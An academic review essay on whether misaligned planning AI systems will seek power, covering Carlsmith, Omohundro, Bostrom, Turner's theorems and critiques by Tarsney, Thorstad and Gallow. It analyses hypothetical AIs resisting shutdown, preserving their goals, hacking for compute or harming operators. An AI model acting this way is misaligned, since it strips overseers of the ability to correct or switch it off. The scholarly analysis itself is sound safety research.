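# Carlsmith's argument that misaligned planning agents will seek power

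## What Carlsmith argues, and what he took from Omohundro and Bostrom

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals, whether human or artificial, will share many instrumental goals, including staying in existence and acquiring resources. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) applied this idea to advanced AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He argued that if an AI system plans in pursuit of a flawed objective and understands how power would help it achieve that objective, we should expect it, by default, to seek power that its designers did not intend it to have.

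A chess robot illustrates the reasoning. Its only goal is to win as many games as it can. It will win no more games once somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to get more, if necessary by breaking into other people's machines. Nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving or stealing, but it has reasons to do both because they would help it win at chess.

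### Omohundro's drives

The robot example comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) described several "drives" that he expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have. A drive, as he used the word, is a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He argued that a goal-seeking system will try to understand and improve itself, keep its goals from changing, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

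In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) uses economics to explain why his argument applies to any design. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to the expected utility theorem, as Omohundro uses it, an agent must behave as if it were maximising the probability-weighted average of some such number. Otherwise it is open to exploitation, meaning it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up anywhere better by their own standards.

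Markets and natural selection remove mistakes like this one only after some competitor has found them. Omohundro thought that a system able to rewrite itself would look for all its mistakes in advance, and would end up close to a perfectly rational maximiser. The drives then follow quickly. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) added that the chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. If the roboticist kept trying to unplug it, the robot would acquire the subgoal of killing the roboticist, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

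The core of this argument needs very little theory. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced it to the observation that a chess player that is switched off plays no chess. The claim that AI systems of every design will turn themselves into maximisers needs much more. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, split Omohundro's thesis in two. They thought it nearly certain that an AI of generic design *could* end up with the drives, but said the stronger claim, that it very likely *would*, depended on assumptions Omohundro had not defended. An agent that others can exploit in theory may lose very little in practice, like people who occasionally buy an extended warranty but otherwise keep their money. And an agent that does not start out as a maximiser might judge it dangerous to become one, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything its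 utility function leaves out.

### Bostrom's definition and his five goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) kept Omohundro's underlying idea but dropped the word "drive", because to him it suggested a psychological urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies.

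Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis. He calls some instrumental values "convergent" because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. This reasoning involves a usefulness claim, that power, or the things on Bostrom's list, would help an agent achieve most final goals, and a pursuit claim, that agents with a wide range of final goals will in fact seek them. Bostrom connects the two claims through intelligence, by which he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals.

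He names five convergent goals and gives a reason for each, usually with a qualification:

- Self-preservation. If a goal extends into the future, an agent that is still around can often do something to promote it. This holds even for an agent that places no value on its own survival.
- Preservation of its goals, which Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. There are exceptions. An agent might, for instance, adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it.
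- Cognitive improvement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions. But reasoning has costs, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own.
- Better technology. It turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values. Against that the agent must set the cost of obtaining the technology and learning to use it.
- Resources. Given mature technology, matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as it had nothing better to do with them.

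Bostrom's strongest conclusion, that an agent would try to acquire resources without limit, applies mainly to a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. Agents that cannot expand easily, or that compete with others of similar strength, may often find that more resources are not worth the effort.

### What Carlsmith changes

Carlsmith takes the same five goals from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and treats them all as ways of gaining or keeping power. He defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. He also suggests thinking of power as having options, since an agent with more options is more likely to be able to reach an outcome it prefers. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea in theorems. Carlsmith admits that a definition like this makes power useful almost automatically, which leaves the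 factual question of what counts as power in the real world. He includes money, computing hardware, energy, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence, and relies on experience for the claim that these serve a very wide variety of ends.

Carlsmith also tries to avoid relying on utility maximisation. His argument requires an AI system that plans, but not one that removes its own irrationalities, so the complaint that Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made against Omohundro doesn't apply to it. He restricts his claim to systems with three properties.

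Carlsmith uses the term APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", to describe a system with three properties. It has advanced capabilities, which means that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done at a high level, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning, which means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And it has strategic awareness, which means that its model of the world is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

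The condition of agentic planning is fairly easy to meet. A system meets it by doing something close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans. It need not contain an explicit formula for its objective, and its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes out a business plan on request, unless it does so to promote some objective of its own. Strategic awareness is harder to achieve. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in making its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

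### Misaligned behaviour and power-seeking

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and arises from problems with the system's objectives rather than from a lack of skill. If a trading system tries to make money for its owner but buys the wrong stock because it misjudged the price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation.

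His main example is an AI system that controls an electrical grid. The designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain kinds of storm. This behavior is misaligned and may be very harmful to the people of town B, but the system is not trying to gain or keep power. It would be if it hacked into extra computers to better calculate how to get electricity to town A, or if it resisted engineers who tried to take away its control of the grid.

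Carlsmith thinks the difference matters a great deal for existential risk. A system that does not seek power can do only as much damage as its present power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. He contrasts an intelligent opponent that actively resists being stopped with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but inert.

Carlsmith needs two more distinctions to state his thesis. A system is fully aligned if it would not behave in misaligned ways on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it does not do so on the inputs it in fact receives. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, so rewiring the system directly does not count. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not withstand brain surgery. Similarly, a system is fully PS-aligned if it would not seek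 power in misaligned ways on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on the inputs it in fact receives.

### The thesis and the inference behind it

Carlsmith called his 2021 thesis "Instrumental Convergence", and he revised the argument in 2024 and 2025. The thesis has two conditions: an APS system is less than fully aligned, and at least some of its misaligned behaviour comes from planning, with strategic awareness, towards a flawed objective. If both hold, Carlsmith argues, our default expectation should be that the system also falls short of full PS-alignment.

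The reasoning concerns one circumstance at a time:

1. In some circumstance, the system would be planning in pursuit of a problematic objective.
2. Seeking power in that circumstance would promote the objective.
3. The model of the world that the system uses in planning puts it in a position to recognise this.
4. So, by default, we should expect it to seek power in that circumstance.

The second condition narrows the thesis considerably, because it requires the fault to show up in the system's strategic planning. Carlsmith is not arguing that every APS system with a fault will try to seize power, let alone every AI system with one. For example, the thesis covers a grid controller that works out a strategy for neglecting town B, but not one that neglects the town through some crude reflex.

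The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. A system is less than fully PS-aligned if it would seek power in a misaligned way on even one physically possible input, including one it never receives. The power-seeking also doesn't have to be catastrophic. Carlsmith uses an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, in which a robot police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains amenable to human instruction.

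In the report, the thesis is part of a six-premise argument about the period to 2070: (1) it will become feasible to build APS systems; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) practically PS-aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in misaligned ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity; and (6) such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The thesis supports the third and fourth premises, to which Carlsmith gave probabilities of 40% and 65%, each conditional on the earlier premises.

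Neither figure is a probability for the thesis itself. Both premises concern what systems do on the inputs they actually receive, while the thesis concerns all possible inputs, so someone can accept the thesis and still doubt the premises. Carlsmith's position is similar. He expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but says he finds it much harder to judge how difficult practical PS-alignment would be.

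### An empirical claim

Carlsmith insists that Instrumental Convergence is an empirical claim that does not follow from the meaning of "agent" or "plan", and he describes systems that would be exceptions to it. One is a more sophisticated version of the grid controller. It plans strategically to send all the electricity to town A but never considers a plan that involves getting more power. Another considers such plans but scores them very low because its objectives, though flawed, count heavily against them.

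Carlsmith thinks such exceptions might actually occur, for instance because training removes the habit of considering power-seeking plans, but he does not expect this to be easy. The first controller plans for town A using a model of the world that accurately represents what more computing power would do for the town. Yet it has to leave that fact out of its planning whenever the fact is relevant, which Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance".

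Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith that people offer a possible parallel, since most of them hardly ever consider plans that involve murder. Carlsmith replied that murder hardly ever serves people's objectives, partly because they object to murder itself and partly because of the consequences they would face, so they lose nothing by not considering it. If murder regularly served their objectives, he would expect them to think of it more often. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about human psychology, and he cites no evidence for it.

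### Hide-and-seek

Carlsmith cites one experiment here, a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simulated agents. According to OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the hiders scored +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the reverse. The playing area contained boxes and ramps that both teams could move and lock in place. The seekers had to stand still at the start, which gave the hiders time to prepare. No agent earned points for touching an object.

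Both teams nevertheless learned during training to compete for the objects. The hiders used boxes to seal themselves into a room, and the seekers learned to get in using a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room with them. In another version of the environment, the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, and the hiders responded by locking every box and ramp in place before the seekers could reach them. The ramps were of no obvious direct use to the hiders, who gained by keeping them from the seekers. Carlsmith suggests that the same dynamic could matter between AI systems and people.

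Carlsmith sees this as a rudimentary case of AI systems "discovering" that resources are useful, with three caveats. The environment was very simple, and it is unclear how much agentic planning to ascribe to the agents. The trainers were also not trying to discourage the behaviour; as far as he could tell, they had designed the game to see whether tool use would emerge.

Another of OpenAI's results strengthens the caveat about planning. When its researchers tried the trained agents on new tasks, the benefits of their earlier training were mixed. The agents could move boxes precisely enough to build a shelter in the game, but with only a little further training they could not use that skill elsewhere. The experiment is decent evidence that training will find and reinforce the control of resources where that control is rewarded. It is much weaker evidence about the agents Carlsmith's thesis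 concerns, which can enter an unfamiliar situation and recognise, from their general understanding of the world, that resources would help them there.

### Two objections

Many people plan and have strategic awareness but show little interest in power, which is odd if those traits lead to power-seeking. They want food, shelter and safety, and they associate seeking power beyond that with a particular kind of greed or ambition. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already raised a similar point against Omohundro, observing that many people reject high-powered careers.

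Carlsmith agrees that most people don't seek much power, and explains this by their circumstances. Most are about as capable as those around them, their time is limited, and laws and social pressure hold them back. Many ways of getting power would also violate moral principles that they care about for their own sake. For most people, it makes little sense to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low. But he thinks nearly everyone will take some power when it is easy to get. Most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, for example.

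The reply is a good one, but it makes power-seeking depend on how an agent's objectives, abilities and surroundings fit together, as Carlsmith himself says. An AI system might not seek power if its abilities or circumstances made power hard to get, just as most people don't. This doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that the system would seek power on some possible input. A forecast about systems in actual use would also need an estimate of how often power will be as easy to get as the billion-dollar cheque across the street.

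Carlsmith cites other critics, including Steven Pinker, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who hold that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will not share that history. He answers that some versions of this objection miss his argument, which rests on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives rather than on an analogy with humans. That usefulness would give an AI system an incentive to seek power whatever its origins. An article in Scientific American makes the same point with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has no innate or programmed wish to survive, but it has an incentive to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

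Carlsmith recognises a better version of the objection. Evolution was not aimed at producing creatures that do not seek power, but engineers could aim for this and might find it fairly easy. He treats how easy it would be as an open question about training, which the usefulness of power does not settle.

### Is "agentic planning" too loose?

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the thesis, but he lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Even if power would help a system and the system can recognize this, it follows that the system will seek power only if agentic planning and strategic awareness are robust enough to support such predictions. Carlsmith says he tried to build this robustness into his definitions, but he concedes that the predictions may not hold for sufficiently weak versions of the concepts.

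Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that avoids concepts such as planning, and credits it to a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It starts from a system whose behaviour brings about a certain kind of outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances. If we should expect the system to keep doing this in a new circumstance, and power would help bring about the outcome there, then we should expect it to seek power there. This version depends almost entirely on how the behaviour generalises, and Carlsmith considers it weaker if training rewarded the outcome only when the system reached it without visible power-seeking. He thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on planning.

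Carlsmith also warns against sliding between weaker and stronger senses of "planning". It is fairly easy to believe that companies will want AI systems that plan, if planning includes whatever AlphaGo does on a Go board. But the prediction about power-seeking requires a system that searches broadly enough to find plans that involve gaining power, and that acts on them when they serve its objective. Evidence that people will build planners in the weaker sense is not yet evidence that they will build this kind of system.

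## What the mathematical theorems about power-seeking prove

Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Alexander Turner in a single footnote, for a formal version of a similar argument. His case does not rest on Turner's theorems, so a flaw in them would not necessarily undermine his thesis. The theorems matter because they are the best-known attempt to prove that power is useful for most goals, and because critics of the power-seeking argument have criticized them.

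Turner and Carlsmith also study different things. Carlsmith predicts how a strategically aware planner with a flawed objective will behave. Turner considers all the objectives an agent could have in a given environment and works out which actions would be optimal for most of them. He assumes that the agent acts optimally for whatever objective it has, but it need not plan or understand anything.

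### States, rewards and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees which state it is in and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a score, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

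Agents may care less about later rewards than earlier ones. The model represents this with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its full value. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent starting there could do in future, averaged over many reward functions:

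$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect from *s* if its reward function were *R*, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in *s* and cannot control that reward. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

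Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on. If it stays on, it moves at the next step to one of three states, A, B or C, and remains there forever. Each state's reward, including shutdown's, is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the shutdown reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that is on can pick the best of the three states, whose reward averages 3/4, so its power is 3/4.

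An agent so patient that one step's delay hardly matters should shut down only when shutdown has the highest reward of the four places where it could end up, which happens in one case out of four. If the agent is so impatient that only the next reward matters, shutting down is best in half of cases, because it is comparing one random number with another.

### The theorem about "most" reward functions

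These figures depend on the distribution from which we draw the rewards. If we were certain that the agent gets reward only for being shut down, the formula would rate shutdown as the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on such an assumption, so they looked at what happens when the same rewards are swapped between states.

Suppose the four final states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. The ratio is the same for any four different numbers. In the paper's terminology, an action tends to be optimal if, whatever reward function we start from, at least as many of its permutations favour that action as favour the alternative. (The paper extends this to probability distributions over reward functions, to cover uncertainty about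 the agent's objective.)

The theorem's symmetry condition requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one. This means that some relabelling of the states, which swaps some of them in pairs and leaves the rest alone, turns everything the agent could do with the smaller set into something it could do with the larger. In the illustration, swapping shutdown with A turns "stay shut down for ever" into "stay in A for ever". Each reward function that makes shutdown best therefore has a swapped version that makes staying on best, so the first kind can never outnumber the second.

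Turner and colleagues prove one version of this result for every discount rate. It requires the copy to match step by step, which few environments satisfy. Even the illustration doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent reaches A one step later than it would reach shutdown. Their more widely applicable version covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, so delays don't matter and only the final destination counts. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one particular resting place if it has others to choose from. It may still pass through a resting place that it can leave, like a robot that pauses in the middle of a room. But it cannot leave shutdown, so for most reward functions it should avoid shutdown altogether. Pac-Man should likewise avoid the nearest ghost for most reward functions, because doing so lets him reach thousands of outcomes instead of one.

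These results do not follow merely from defining power as being well placed to achieve goals. The paper includes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the action that leads to less power is optimal twice as often. More power is worth more on average, but for most reward functions in that environment, the action that leads to it yields less reward than the alternative. The theorem therefore needs its conditions on the environment, and Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition" could not replace them.

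The main weakness is that "most" refers to a count that gives every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be likelier to specify some of the permuted reward functions than others, and AI designers usually try to specify a good one. The three-to-one ratio in the illustration is therefore not the odds that a real system would resist shutdown. One of Thorstad's objections is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Turner and colleagues also state that agents in real tasks often can't observe the whole environment, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

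### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality and consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads it to the first set, permuting that setting can redirect it to the second. If each such setting has *n* permuted versions that redirect the procedure, with no overlap between the versions of different settings, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. In their Pac-Man example, the possible endings are a ghost, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six orders favour the ghost and four favour a fruit. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable,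 so the theorem does not cover it.

This makes the result much more general, but it also makes the conclusion weaker than the title suggests. A procedure that ignores its reward function and picks an ending at random counts as retargetable, so it too "tends to seek power". Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable and hence, beyond some level, will produce agents that seek power in the real world. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room whatever it is rewarded for, whereas Go-Explore, which explores much better, can probably be redirected to many endings. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have since tried to extend the approach to trained agents.

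The procedure's behavior also depends on what we can redirect it between. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder, and it has four other moves. If we can redirect the procedure only between immediate moves, it will choose one of those four under most settings, and the player will die. If we can redirect it between final outcomes, it will usually choose to climb down, because far more outcomes are available to a living player. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying and less useful in practice.

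### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) tried to defend what he thought was right in the claim that power is a convergent goal, and to state the idea without the formalism of reinforcement learning. He was responding to J. Dmitri Gallow, who had argued that power-seeking is not among the convergent goals, and to David Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

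Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy it could follow gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but assumes almost nothing about what it values. He draws its utility function at random, subject to three conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no range of utility functions is ruled out, and the agent is certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

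What follows depends on what "larger" means. Tarsney's two simplest definitions are:

- Inclusion. One position offers every lottery that the other offers, and some more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. It need not strictly prefer it, since the extra lotteries may be of no use to it.
- Interiority. One position's lotteries lie strictly inside the other's, so that the agent could shift the probabilities a little in any direction. A random agent will then choose the more powerful position with probability 1. Whatever its favourite lottery in the weaker position, it can improve on it in the stronger one by moving some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

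These results are close to elementary, as Tarsney says, but they imply that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it. They also cover several of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. An agent also never loses a lottery by getting free information, because it can ignore what it learns.

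Real choices are rarely this simple, since almost every option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney therefore also allows outcomes to swap places, much as Turner does with rewards. One position then counts as more powerful than another if its lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other's. This covers many more cases but gives weaker predictions. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the position that contains the copy, and strictly more likely if the copy lies in the interior.

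Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents will choose. His proof uses a choice between two branches, which can be illustrated with ten outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 11/12 from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. So easily pleased agents prefer the power to prevent an outcome, while fussy agents prefer the power to make an outcome more likely. Ranking either power as greater therefore wouldn't predict the choice of an agent whose goals we know nothing about.

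Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome for certain would have every lottery available to it, so no agent could do better in any other position. And because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, coming close to absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that convergence will be more predictive if AI agents have a good chance of gaining such power, unless the downsides of seeking it are very large or their prospects are already excellent without it. It will be much less predictive if they have many rivals of similar strength. Bostrom had limited his strongest conclusion in nearly the same way.

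### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if the theorems are correct, they do not support the fear that AI will take control from people. That fear requires the catastrophic pursuit claim, which says that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about avoiding shutdown. They would help explain why people could not easily stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but they give no reason to think that the system would try.

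Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. Tarsney leaves the same question open, and gives an example in which one agent's power does not reduce another's. Friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking, so in Tarsney's sense they all have absolute power over the pizza. Thorstad adds that an agent might want to be well placed to achieve its goals because its goal is to save the whales or to benefit humanity.

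This seems right as a criticism of anyone who cites the theorems as proof of an existential threat. It weakens Carlsmith's thesis much less, because the thesis does not require the power-seeking to be catastrophic. A system that resisted engineers who tried to switch it off would satisfy it. A defender can also point out that agents are likely to come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, which Tarsney himself finds plausible. But that premise is about the relations between AI systems and people, and the theorems don't establish it.

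### Dreamland

Thorstad's other challenge is to the counting of reward functions itself. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but, say, count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner's theorem, entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

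If we replace shutdown in the earlier illustration with ten such states, the agent has 13 possible end states, and the best one is in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. Turner's formula even gives an agent in Dreamland more power than one that stays on (10/11 versus 3/4).

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. They can accept the result, in which case the danger is easily fixed by building a Dreamland and teaching AI systems about it. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it requires giving up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

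In his essay *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that the rules of a game and the way the agent encodes what it observes determine how many states there are. He is responding to a related worry, that we could describe Pac-Man's death as 5 googolplex states that look the same to us instead of as a single state, and he says this description is false of Pac-Man. His argument deals with a Dreamland that exists only in somebody's description, but not with one that engineers build. Turner grants that if the extra states were real and reward functions could tell them apart, optimal policies would tend to "die" at once.

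A better answer for the defender is to assign rewards to features of the world instead of to individual states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where they attach rewards to the items the player is carrying, such as keys and swords, and permute the values of those items. Two screens that show the same items then always have the same reward. If an AI system's objectives likewise concern features of the world, and the ten sheep-counting states have the same features, those states must all share one reward. They then count as a single state, and Dreamland is best in one case out of four, just as shutdown was.

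This answer makes the result depend on which features an AI system's objectives are about, and no theorem can establish what those features are. Carlsmith's argument avoids the problem because it starts from a particular objective. His faulty grid controller has the objective of sending electricity to town A. It would have no reason to enter Dreamland, however many states the engineers added, because none of them would supply the town with power.

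## Whether an agent that would benefit from power will pursue it

More power would help the faulty grid controller send electricity to town A, but it doesn't follow that the controller will try to get more power. The argument's philosophical critics think its defenders infer the second claim from the first too quickly. Bostrom already makes this inference in his definition, where he treats the claim that agents will pursue power as an implication of the claim that power would be useful to them.

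In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow offers himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it and would probably fail anyway. When people say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to get something, they may mean that having it would be useful, or that trying to get it would be rational. Gallow points out that the first is easier to show, but only the second helps us predict what the system will do.

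Risk and effort explain Gallow's case. Thorstad gives an example without the risk. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad sees another gap between the pursuit claim and the catastrophic pursuit claim. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't find the prospect attractive. Misalignment alone doesn't close this gap. An AI system that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. Thorstad thinks a system would do that only if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment or cared about something else enough to outweigh it.

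Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face fewer drawbacks in acquiring power, and so would be more willing to acquire it. He answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this assumes something about the agent's desires. His answer seems only half right. A more capable agent needs less time for the same job and is less likely to fail, whatever it wants. But capability does not make an agent mind theft any less, and Thorstad refrains from robbing a bank because he minds theft.

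Carlsmith's 2021 thesis has to cross only the first gap, since it does not require the power-seeking to be catastrophic.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow also tests the pursuit claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we don't know, and asks what it would choose if it were perfectly rational. He randomly assigns each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy Sia. He assumes that all the numbers have the same expected value, that each is as likely to be above that value as below it by the same amount, and that learning one number doesn't help us predict the others.

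Gallow chose this set-up because Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He suspects that an AI system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, but he sets this doubt aside to see what follows.

If Sia makes a single choice between two options, it is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them is its own destruction. With three or more options, a bias appears towards choices that leave less to chance. An uncertain option's expected utility is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to lie near the middle, while a certain option is more likely to be either the best or the worst. If the numbers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an option *A* has standard deviation

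$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome *W* if Sia chooses *A*. Suppose, for illustration, that Sia can have one outcome for certain or take either of two coin tosses between other outcomes. It will choose the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time.

Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. The first is towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose whichever of *a* and *b* it prefers, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Gallow allows Sia to care about the change itself, so getting *a* with its old desires and getting *a* with new ones have separate random values. Sia therefore compares the better of two random values with a third. If all three come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires in two cases out of three.

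The other bias is towards having more choices later. In one of Gallow's games, Sia is offered a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first is its favourite one time in ten, so it waits in the other nine. Gallow finds a bias towards waiting whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or predicts its later choices, although he warns that the size of such a bias may differ between the two.

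This resembles what Turner and Tarsney found, but Gallow does not think it supports the rest of Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive improvement, better technology or resources. If anything, Sia leaves more to chance by improving its mind, because it can't know what it will choose afterwards. A bias towards later choices can also lead Sia to risk its survival. Suppose it can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If Sia commits itself to a plan, it is much more likely to play, since many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option.

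Gallow concludes that the biases give Bostrom only weak support. An option can be more likely than its rivals and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. It is also unclear whether the biases make Sia more or less likely to try to eliminate humanity. An attempt might leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. Sia might also face fewer choices in a world without people, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. Its bias towards keeping its desires might lead it to resist being shut down and altered, but people could also help it get what it wants.

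### Goals that need the agent to keep running

The odds between survival and destruction are even because Gallow assigns random, separate values to worlds in which Sia survives and worlds in which it is destroyed, and nothing in a one-off choice makes survival useful for anything. The roulette result arises similarly, because Sia's desires treat being safe after no rounds, after one round and after two rounds as different outcomes with unrelated values. An agent that wanted only to calculate as many digits of π as possible would not care how many rounds it had played. It would take the safe option at once, because each round puts the calculation at risk for no gain.

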